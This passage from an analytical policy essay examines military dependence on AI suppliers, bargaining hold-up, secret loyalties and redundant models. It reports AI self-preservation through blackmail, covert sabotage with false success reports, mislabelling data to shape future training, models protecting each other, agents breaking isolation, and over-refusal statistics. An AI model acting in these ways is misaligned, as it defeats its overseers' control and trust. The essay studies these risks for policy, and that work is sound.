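Kahn described the Pentagon's version of Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised information and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. When staff lost it, they could continue their work more slowly by reading reports and searching spreadsheets. A government whose air defences ran on an AI system could fall back on people only if it still had crews who knew how to operate the missiles.

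Anthropic was also an unusually easy supplier to leave. It offered to help, could not interfere with the running copies, and had at least three large competitors. A system that controlled weapons would probably need much longer testing, because it could shoot down an airliner by mistake. But the Pentagon's staff had little reason to hurry while Claude still worked, and they would surely have moved faster if it had stopped working during the war. Seven months is probably more than a determined government would need to replace a model that gives advice, but probably too little to replace one that operates a force.

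## When the AI system is the one bargaining

The Pentagon could keep using Claude during its dispute with Anthropic because the company could not stop the copies already on military networks. If an AI system operated a country's air defences, anyone who could make it stand idle would have leverage over the government. That might be the company that made the system, an official or engineer it secretly obeys, or the system itself. Each wants different things and has different things to lose, so the same loss from a break-up could lead to very different demands.

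### The company that trains the next version

The appeals court in Washington saw a risk even in a supplier that cannot shut off copies already running. According to its opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

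The court's point matters more the longer a replacement takes. Suppose an AI force that no longer gets updates loses five percentage points of its original value each month as the enemy adapts. If protection is worth 10 a month and the switching cost is 40, a government that needs seven months to replace the force would face a break-up cost of 54, about half the 110 it would face if the maker could stop everything at once. If replacement took 24 months, the break-up cost would be 185, about two-thirds of the 280 in the basic example. An old copy is therefore good insurance for a government that can replace its supplier within a year, but much weaker insurance if replacement takes longer.

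A company has a good deal to lose by using this leverage, since its other customers would notice. An individual inside the company or the government may have different interests.

### An official or engineer whom the system obeys

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a government needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this need. A head of state could have military systems built to obey him alone. A company executive could secretly train a model to serve him, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself. They note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene, so a plotter might need to control only a small part of an automated force.

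Their subject is coups, but the same control could be used for hold-up. If an AI air force obeyed only the president, he could ground it until parliament passed his budget. Parliament would then depend on him as a government depends on its only supplier, even though the state owned every aircraft. With a human air force, he would need pilots willing to leave the country undefended for his budget.

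An AI system that secretly obeys someone else is harder to guard against because nobody knows whom to bargain with. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's or state's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. Researchers can already train such loyalties into models whose weights are public, in ways that escape audits limited to the model's prompts and answers. The paper also mentions a commercial model that regularly looked up one individual's opinions before answering some political questions. This shows that a commercial model can favour one person's views, though that is far less serious than a hidden command to ground an air force.

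*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more hopeful about defences. It argues that a dangerous secret loyalty must meet several conditions at once. Training has to produce the intended loyalty rather than a cruder habit, such as favouring every authoritarian government. The model has to hide the loyalty from its developer. It must also be capable enough, and in the right place, to do serious harm, for example by training its successors or controlling machines.

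The loyalty must also survive later training. If an engineer inserts it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of ordinary training may remove it, unless the engineer has also taught the model to resist being changed. A ministry could therefore look for resistance to retraining as a sign of tampering, although a capable model might pretend to accept the changes.

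The same essay argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than bad aims a model develops by accident, partly because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody. It identifies about 25 possible beneficiaries who would be especially worth checking for, such as hostile leaders and the heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 insiders with access to training systems. Catching one loyalty may also expose the person behind it. Another suggestion, that companies need only monitor what humans tell their automated researchers to do, is less convincing, because the essay's main concern is senior executives, who it says can bypass monitoring.

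Making a demand would also reveal a secret loyalty. If an air-defence system stopped working and an engineer then asked for money, the government would suspect the engineer. Even then, it might have to pay, because replacing the system would take months. But the engineer would face prison, which makes R, the provider's own loss, much larger than a company's loss of a contract. The engineer may therefore prefer to use the loyalty quietly, or to wait and attempt a coup.

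Someone who used an AI system to attempt a coup might not keep control. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argues that this person would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the system had aims of its own, the attempt would make it easy for the system to take power instead.

### What would the system itself lose?

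Unlike an officer, an AI system has no salary, pension or family to lose, and it may survive an invasion. How much it would lose by leaving depends entirely on its values, which its training largely determines.

The table uses the basic bargaining example, where the government would lose 280 in a break-up and officers who would lose 20 can demand an extra 130. The values of R for the AI systems are invented, and "none" in the last row means the system has nothing to ask for.

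| What the AI system values | Its loss if replaced (R) | Extra demand |
|---|---|---|
| Something the government can give, but not its own continuation | 0 | 140 |
| Continuing to run, among other things | 100 | 90 |
| Continuing to run, far above anything else | 400 | −60 |
| Nothing that replacement would take away or a concession would provide | 0 | none |

Reducing R from 20 to zero adds only 10 to the demand, but it makes the threat to leave more believable, because the system loses nothing by carrying it out. Such a system can also wait longer. In the earlier example of a stoppage with five years left on the contract, the provider lost 2 for each idle month and could get 240. If it lost nothing while idle, an equal split would give it 300, but the government's option to replace it would cap what it could get at 280.

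The formula assumes that the system can only accept a deal or leave. Under that assumption, a system that valued its own continuation very highly would be in a weak bargaining position. At an R of 400, the government could impose worse terms and the system would still prefer to stay. But a system about to be deleted might also try to prevent the deletion. It may lose nothing more by trying, so even a small chance of success would make sabotage or blackmail worthwhile to it.

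A promise to store the system and run it again later could change that calculation. Suppose continued operation is worth 200 to the system and the promise is worth 150. If resisting and failing would forfeit the promise, the system gains by resisting only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent. If the system believed the government had only an even chance of keeping its word, that threshold would fall to 37.5 per cent.

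A system might instead care only about the job, for example keeping missiles off a city. It would have no reason to mind a replacement that did the job equally well, and R would be near zero without leading to any demand. If it believed the replacement was worse, or would serve different ends, it would have a reason to object. The system's opinion of its successor could therefore matter more than any desire to survive.

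### Two AI agents play the hold-up game

The closest experiment to a hold-up by AI is commercial. Yao and colleagues had AI agents play the hold-up game mentioned earlier, in which a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit for one buyer. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol played each other in both roles, and GPT-6.1 Sol also played itself. The researchers told each model to maximise its own side's profit. The human comparison comes from a laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz (2011), in which people played the same kind of game for euros.

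What differs from game to game is the contract, and so what the buyer can do once the seller has decided whether to adapt.

| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | Human pairs that invested | Agent pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | As above, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common price | Not tried | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
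| Binding option | The buyer pays $15,000 or never gets the unit | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer pays $15,000 or offers another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The binding option works because the buyer will pay $15,000 for an adapted unit, worth $22,000, but not for an unadapted one, worth $10,000. The seller therefore adapts and earns $7,000. If the buyer is allowed to offer another price, it can let the option lapse and offer $1,000, just as it could without a contract. Under the fixed price, the seller gets $15,000 whether it adapts or not. It would therefore not adapt, and the agents playing buyers refused to sign.

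People were much more willing to invest under the renegotiable option than without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the $15,000 became a reference point, a price both sides felt entitled to even though the buyer could ignore it. The agents showed no sign of such an effect. In 288 games with the renegotiable option, no seller adapted, and one explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

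No seller adapted a unit in those games, so Yao and colleagues separately asked buyers what they would offer for one that the seller had already adapted. No buyer offered more than $1,000, even when the amounts were tripled and the unit was worth $66,000, so the sellers had been right not to trust them.

The agents might have been repeating what economics courses teach about options protecting investment. To check, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the buyer would exercise the option even on an unadapted unit, which made adapting a waste of money. None of the 48 sellers in those games adapted. In another test, the buyer made the investment, and either the buyer or a computer program set the price. Opus and Sol made the most profitable choice in all 768 decisions, investing only when they set the price themselves.

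Larger models now have the skill to exploit a partner's weak position, but smaller models did less well. When GPT-5.6 Luna set the price, it gave up an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering the program far more than necessary. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up $31,800.

Yao and colleagues also removed the sentence telling the agents to maximise profit and stopped asking sellers what they expected to earn. Investment was still zero without a contract and with the renegotiable option, and still 100 per cent with the binding one. The result therefore did not depend on an explicit instruction to maximise profit. But the agents still represented a business, and one of the two sets of prompts still described the payoffs as profit, so the result does not show that they wanted money for themselves.

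The agents had no stake of their own in these games. No one threatened to replace them, they could not withhold a service the other side depended on, and they would never meet their partner again. The results show that such agents can exploit a partner that has already committed itself, and a company or ministry should expect them to do so on its behalf. People used only about half their leverage in some of the bargaining experiments described earlier, but a missile maker negotiating through an agent like these might use all of its leverage.

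The binding option would be hard to copy in defence because it protects the seller only if the buyer can never buy the unit at any other price. A ministry that let an option on air-defence upgrades lapse could hardly promise never to buy them later, since it might badly need them the next time the enemy changed its missiles.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's tests in 2025 gave models something closer to a stake of their own. *Agentic Misalignment* (Willison) describes the first, in which Claude Opus 4 received emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models, its own and other companies', in similar situations. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a version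 in which the model controlled a fictional company's email account and discovered the compromising facts by reading the messages.

Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or other misconduct in up to 96 per cent of test scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. It did so most often when it faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had been given. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* notes that Anthropic said at the time it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

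These models were not holding up their employer in the economic sense, because the company could manage without them and they threatened to expose a secret, not to stop work. The tests are better evidence about R. One model, told that its goal was to serve American interests, wrote in its reasoning that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability". Taken at face value, this reasoning implies that the model acted to avoid replacement because its goal would suffer, but a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted.

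The most obvious criticism is that the tests resemble fiction. Within a few minutes, the model learns that it will be replaced and that the person responsible is involved in a scandal, and it has an obvious use for the scandal. Anthropic's own researchers largely accept this criticism. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and did what it had learned to expect an AI to do in such stories. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so it had little guidance for acting on its own. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more often when the instructions gave it a name other than Claude.

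That explanation makes the tests weaker evidence of a settled wish to survive. It is less reassuring to a government, because a model that sabotages a radar while playing a part does as much damage as one that wants to survive, and war often produces dramatic situations that could prompt such behavior.

### Training a model to accept replacement

If training produced the behaviour, training might also remove it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which a model declined to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This reduced its average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the model in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

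A set of conversations in which a human faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. It probably also carries over better to new situations because it is so unlike the tests. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

After the advice training, a model facing the same decommissioning considered blackmail but rejected it, reasoning that the company's leaders had approved the change and were entitled to set new priorities. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods, never misbehaved in the original tests. If a system running an air force reasoned this way, it would make no demands when the government replaced it.

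But a government could not safely assume that every system with a good score would behave like this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero because it was trained on situations similar to the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar ones much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods cannot rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would do something catastrophic.

Newer tests have found different kinds of disobedience. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a fictional AI laboratory overrules a model's ethical objections and asks it to run an experiment on another model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one, it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success, admitting this only when a manager asked directly. Among the eleven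 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once in 20 runs, but open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team.

Open interference resembles an officer's refusal on principle, and the government at least knows it needs another way to do the job. Secret interference would be far more dangerous in a war, because commanders would send people into an area they wrongly believed the system was defending.

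Another of these tests bears on whether a model that accepts its own replacement also accepts how later models will be trained. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label records in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions said that future models would be trained to avoid whatever received that label, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. When the training would discourage compliance instead, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. Some of its errors were therefore attempts to make later models keep behaviour it approved of. When it had an explicit option to decline, it mostly did so, and wrong labels fell to 4.4 per cent.

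Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures and often tailored them to particular models. The labelling records all showed Claude refusing to help with surveillance or with distressing experiments on AIs, and other Claude models may be especially inclined to defend those refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and this suspicion may have partly affected its behaviour.

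None of these experiments shows an AI system withholding work to get better terms for itself. The 2025 models acted as though they had something to lose from being replaced, while the retrained Claude models mostly acted as though they did not. The newer results suggest that an AI force would be more likely to object to a particular order, or to how its successor was being trained, than to demand better terms. Lynch and colleagues report a real case of pressure that also concerned a single decision, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

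Like the blackmail in the tests, that attack relied on information about a person. An air-defence system does not need such information, but a military assistant may have a lot of it. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that governments should treat models on classified networks as they treat staff who could misuse their access. A ministry could start by making personnel files and the minister's email inaccessible to the system that aims its missiles.

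## Would keeping several AI models cap the power?

A ministry that distrusts its AI system can keep another one ready. In the strongest version, the second model is already certified and regularly exercised on the same tasks, and it takes over within hours or days if the first one refuses. This cuts the replacement time, T, to almost nothing and removes most of what the provider could demand.

A government can have contracts with two suppliers and still lack this protection. The second contract settles the price and legal terms, but engineers would still have to install the new model, connect it to the radars and test it. With a tested standby, they have already done this. If crews use several models every day, they also know each one's faults.

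The table applies the earlier bargaining example to an AI system that would take two years to replace from scratch. Protection is again worth 10 a month, and the provider would lose 20 by leaving. The times and switching costs are invented.

| Arrangement | Time to take over | Break-up cost (D) | Extra demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | 24 months | 280 | 130 |
| Contract with another vendor | 18 months | 220 | 100 |
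| Tested standby | 3 days | 20 | 0 |
| Two models sharing the work equally | 3 days, for half the work | 6 | −7 |

The negative figure somewhat overstates the government's advantage, because a company with only half the work would have less to lose by leaving.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". But the list mixes model makers with data-centre operators and a company that mainly designs chips, so the agreements do not give the Pentagon eight interchangeable models.

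Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the less sensitive GenAI.mil platform at the end of August. Staff can now use all three and gain practice with each, but an analyst may still have built a month's work around one of them.

### A design in which the state owns the switch

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes a six-layer system in which companies supply the models and the state owns everything around them. Suppose a radar picks up an unknown aircraft. The first layer records where the data came from and how reliable it is. In the second, one or more models assess the aircraft and suggest options. The third, which the state controls, chooses the model for each task and decides when to fall back on another. The fourth applies the state's own rules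 and sends difficult cases to human reviewers. In the fifth, an authorised person approves or rejects any serious action. The sixth logs the model, its version, its instructions and what people did, so that staff can investigate mistakes and return to an earlier version.

Every model must deliver its answers in a common format so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The state must also plan how to operate with reduced capability when no suitable model is available. Wei and Shu want buyers to ask whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. This is close to asking for the break-up cost before signing a contract.

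Nobody has shown that the design works. Wei and Shu call their argument "conceptual rather than experimental", and they withhold the internal mechanisms as trade secrets. A ministry that bought the third layer from a company with the same policy would have a new sole supplier. The design is also for systems that advise commanders, and human approval of every serious action may be too slow when a missile is 30 seconds away.

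Reluctance that a developer has trained into a model is a harder problem, because the state's software cannot remove it by giving orders. The software can only send the task to another model, which may be reluctant too.

### What Congress has asked for

American lawmakers have focused on making suppliers easier to change. The defence law for fiscal 2026 required intelligence agencies to draft template contract terms that favour interoperability and reduce the agencies' dependence on proprietary information, but Tech Policy Press pointed out that it did not require them to use those terms.

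The bill for fiscal 2027, still before Congress in mid-November, would go further. According to the *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Senator Warren's office, the Senate committee's version requires competition when the Pentagon buys AI and cloud computing, and gives priority to technology that works with several vendors. That version draws on the *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act* (2025), published by Representative Fallon's office, which defines multi-cloud technology as technology that lets data, applications and programs move between systems and work together.

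Section 1512 of a House Armed Services subcommittee's May draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* aims to get new AI systems onto the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Officials would have to measure how long approval actually takes and report to Congress each year until 2030, which would finally give outsiders a regular estimate of part of T. But the section covers only platforms that serve many parts of the department, not those built for a single program or mission, so it would probably exclude an air-defence system. Another section, which matters more for weapons, would require the Pentagon to write procedures for quickly fielding a system after a major change to its model.

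These provisions should shorten the wait for a substitute, but none requires the Pentagon to keep a second model tested on the same job.

### When the standby refuses too

A standby is little use if it refuses as well. Let q be the probability that it does so, given that the first model has already refused. The expected break-up cost is then

q × D(alone) + (1 − q) × D(standby)

where D(alone) is the cost with no working alternative, 280 in this example, and D(standby) is the cost with one, 20. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a crisis in which protection is worth 50 a month.

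| Chance that the standby also refuses (q) | Expected break-up cost | Extra demand | Expected break-up cost in a crisis | Extra demand in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 13 | 146 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 65 | 632 | 306 |
| 1 | 280 | 130 | 1,240 | 610 |

A one-in-ten chance of joint refusal, which looks tolerable in peacetime, lets the provider demand 63 in a crisis. That is about half of what it could get in peacetime if the government had no standby.

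The standby's ordinary refusal rate is a poor guide to q, the share of orders refused by the first model that the standby would also refuse. Suppose each model refuses 5 orders in every 100. If their refusals are independent, the standby will carry out 95 per cent of the orders that the first model refuses, and q is 0.05. If they refuse the same five orders, q is 1.

Two companies holding out for money are unlikely to both refuse for long, because the government needs only one of them and each has a reason to settle for slightly less than the other. A joint refusal is more likely when both models object to the order itself, share a fault, or coordinate.

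### Different models, similar mistakes

Most of the evidence on shared faults comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

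Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for a ministry, which would want the two best models available.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. To adjust for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then looked for a way to predict which pairs of 38 models would fail together. Their measure treats two models as similar if their writing takes up much less space when compressed together than separately, which indicates shared patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs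 and 0.086 for the most different, which is 48 per cent lower. The more obvious method, comparing the meaning of the models' answers, predicted almost nothing by itself.

A ministry could use such a test to choose its standby model, since the test requires only samples of each model's writing. But even the most different pairs of models failed together more often than chance would predict, so the ministry should not expect the standby to fail independently of the main model.

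Forecasting is closer to military work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper suggests that the errors are also correlated because the models learned from much of the same internet text, had similar training on human ratings and share a basic architecture. If one model failed to predict an enemy's attack, its standby might therefore fail to predict it too.

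*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes training that directly limits how often accurate models are wrong on the same inputs. A government could ask for this in a standby model it paid to develop. A commercial developer has less reason to provide it, since customers mostly want the best model rather than one that fails differently.

### Do they refuse the same orders?

Models differ much more in what they refuse. In *RefusalBench* (2026), 14 models from companies other than Anthropic refused between 0.1 and 94.6 per cent of prompts about biological research, with no clear pattern by company. If one model refused a government's request, the government could probably have found another that would answer.

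*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 military questions, which US Army veterans had written to be realistic but likely to provoke refusals. The refusal rate ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so benefits from showing that ordinary ones refuse too much.

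Their figures put limits on q even without a list of which questions each model refused. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 per cent, and Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent with its reasoning mode off. These add up to 136.8 per cent, so the two must have refused at least 36.8 per cent of the questions in common. If Grok were the standby for GPT 5.2, q on these questions would be between 0.39 and 0.44. With its reasoning mode on, Grok refused 83.3 per cent, and q would be at least 0.82. Changing one setting could therefore make a standby far less useful, even if it had passed its tests.

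These numbers overstate how often models would refuse in everyday use, since the veterans picked questions that models tend to refuse, and a version made for the military might refuse fewer. On the broader military questions of *ARMOR 2025* (2026), the model with the most refusals, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused only 9, or 1.7 per cent. But refusals tended to concentrate in serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they should treat detainees. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models from different developers refuse in different styles, but all refuse more on certain sensitive topics. An average over routine tasks would therefore understate q for the orders most likely to cause a dispute.

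Orders to seize power are a good example. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models responded when asked to help people gain power or take it from others. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent, but every model refused most often when the user wanted to take power from someone else, rather than only gain power or only reduce another person's. Refusal of these power grabs rose from 13.8 per cent when the victim was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. If the first model in an AI force refused a president's order to close parliament, the standby might refuse too. Most citizens would be glad of that, and a high q is a fault only if the order was legitimate.

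Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when a request to shift power came from an AI agent instead of a person. If an AI program passed on the orders in Wei and Shu's third layer, that alone might make both models more likely to refuse.

A ministry could estimate q by collecting the orders that its first model refuses in exercises and giving them to the standby. It would need many such orders, because even if the standby carried out all of 30, the ministry could be 95 per cent confident only that q was below about 0.1, which still allows the demand of 63 in a crisis.

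### Models that protect or help each other

Two models might also refuse together because one acts to protect the other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from American and Chinese developers and found that all of them sometimes acted to protect another model without being told to. Some deliberately made errors or pretended to cooperate. The behaviour was more common when the other model had been cooperative in the past, with rates of up to 99 per cent.

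The eight models included Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in Anthropic's original blackmail tests. A model that accepts its own replacement may still resist when another model is at risk. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that models may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or may be copying the way people protect each other.

This complicates the choice between keeping a second model on standby and having both models share the daily work. Sharing the work lets one model replace the other faster, but it gives them a history of cooperation, which made models more likely to protect each other in these tests. A ministry could reduce the risk by storing the first model instead of deleting it, and telling the standby model that it has done so. Or it could tell the standby model nothing about the first. There is little evidence yet for either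 remedy.

AI agents have already cooperated outside a staged test of loyalty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through shared software and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them.

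All of these agents belonged to one company, and many had the same problem, an impossible task. The incident is therefore weak evidence that rival companies' models would cooperate against a government. It is much better evidence that separation can fail without the operator knowing, because OpenAI wrongly believed its agents were isolated. A standby that shares a network or a software store with the first model may be less independent than the ministry thinks.

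### The supplier that all the models need

Adding models doesn't reduce the power of a supplier they all depend on. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven but kept Palantir, whose platform US Central Command had used in the Iran war. If a new platform would take two years to build, the break-up cost with Palantir is still 280, however many models Palantir's platform can run.

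Better models may even strengthen the platform owner's position. Suppose competition between model makers raises the value of the whole system from 10 to 15 a month. The cost of losing the platform then rises from 280 to 400, and its owner can demand 190 instead of 130. There is no evidence that Palantir has made such a demand. But a government that has secured a choice of models should next examine its dependence on the company that connects them.

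The models also share a dependence on data centres. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that nearly all AI systems rely on infrastructure companies for computing, storage and networks, and that AI supply chains lack the spare parts and separable components that make ordinary failures easier to contain. Three models in one company's data centre would all stop if that company cut them off. A chip maker has slower leverage because it can delay the next order, but the processors already installed keep running, which gives the government time to look for another supplier.

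An AI supplier can also provide the military with seemingly unrelated services. SpaceX provides both Grok and the Starshield satellite service, so a dispute over Grok could put military communications at risk. Adding SpaceX as an AI supplier made the Pentagon less dependent on the others but gave SpaceX another product it could withhold.

Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace the Pentagon's dependence on technology companies to decades of privatisation in military technology. In late October, they were still unsure whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. If they are right about the cause, contracts with several companies will protect the Pentagon from any one company's demands but leave it dependent on the industry.

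### What a standby costs

A second model needs almost as much checking as the first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counted 378 reported uses of AI across the Pentagon as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by then. If one person needed two weeks to check a standby model for each use, three people would need almost five years to check all 378. Other offices could help, and many of the uses need no standby or involve no language model, so it makes sense to start with the few systems whose loss would leave the country vulnerable.

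Whether the standby is worth the money depends on how often the government expects to face a demand. With q at 0.1, the standby in the example cuts the demand by 117 in peacetime and by 547 in a crisis. If the government expected a peacetime demand once in 20 years and a crisis demand once in 100, the standby would save about 11 a year on average. It would be worth more if a provider might actually leave, because the government would also keep most of its protection.

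The different strengths that Michael praised make the Pentagon's models imperfect substitutes, so a standby may be worse at the job. When staff write instructions to suit one model's strengths, they make an investment specific to that model and lose it by switching. They could instead rely only on what every model does well, which would make switching easy but give up some performance every day. The government might accept that loss for air defence, but it would hardly be worth it for drafting letters.

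A government also cannot rely on the same standby model twice. Once the standby takes over, its maker becomes the only provider and can make demands of its own. The government would then need a third model in preparation, or a way to bring the first one back.

Finally, every extra model is another system to secure. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of containing a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With two models, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04 per cent, but the chance that at least one is compromised is nearly 4 per cent. Adding a second model therefore helps if the worry is that the defences will stand idle, but increases the danger if a single compromised model could fire on the wrong aircraft. The ministry could keep the standby model disconnected from live weapons until it is needed and exercise it on a simulator, though a model that recognises a simulator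 may behave better there than it would in a war.

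## Would keeping human reserves cap the power?

A second AI model may refuse the same orders as the first or share its faults. Human reserves can refuse too, but they are less likely than a second model to fail for the same reason as the first. They also cost far more and are much slower in some kinds of fighting.

### Three jobs for a reserve

The largest reserve would fight in place of the AI force. A smaller one would perform only essential functions, such as air defence around the capital and the main port, while engineers installed a replacement. The smallest would only guard the weapons, fuel and communications, so that whoever had stopped the AI force could not use them or withhold them from its replacement.

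Suppose the AI force does the work of 1,000 soldiers who would each cost $100,000 a year. Keeping four guards on watch at each of three sites takes 60 people, because each post needs about five people to cover every hour of the year. Suppose also that the guards cut the replacement time, T, from 24 months to 18 by giving engineers immediate access to the radars and launchers. The other figures in the table are also invented. Money is in millions of dollars, and a crisis again makes protection five times as valuable.

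| Job of the reserve | People | Reserve share (r) | Replacement time (T) | Extra demand | Extra demand in a crisis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 0 | 24 months | 130 | 610 | 0 |
| Guard weapons, fuel and communications | 60 | 0 | 18 months | 100 | 460 | 6 |
| Also hold essential functions | 200 | 0.4 | 18 months | 64 | 280 | 20 |
| Fight in place of the AI force | 1,000 | 1 | 18 months | 10 | 10 | 100 |

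The full-strength reserve keeps protection from lapsing, so a crisis does not change the demand. The provider can still demand 10, as in the basic example, because the switching cost, K, exceeds the provider's loss, R. The reserve's own technicians might eliminate this demand by installing the substitute more cheaply, but the government would be paying for its defence twice.

The 200-person reserve supplies two-fifths of the protection with a fifth of the people, because it defends the most valuable places first. The American government achieved something similar in 1981, when most of its air traffic controllers went on strike.

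### The air traffic controllers' strike

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control. According to the FAA's *A System in Turmoil*, the controllers' union, PATCO, wanted a package that would have cost more than $700 million a year at first. In June 1981 negotiators agreed on one costing about $40 million in its first year. The union's president had promised that "the skies will be silent", and the members rejected the deal by 13,495 votes to 616.

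About 12,300 controllers went on strike on 3 August, although the law forbade federal employees to do so. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 875 did, and the FAA fired roughly 11,400, later reinstating 440 on appeal. The number of controllers, including trainees, fell from about 16,375 to 4,200. Some 3,000 supervisors took over radar screens and control towers, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800 of their own controllers, out of 10,000 according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*. This gave the FAA about 8,000 people, half its former strength.

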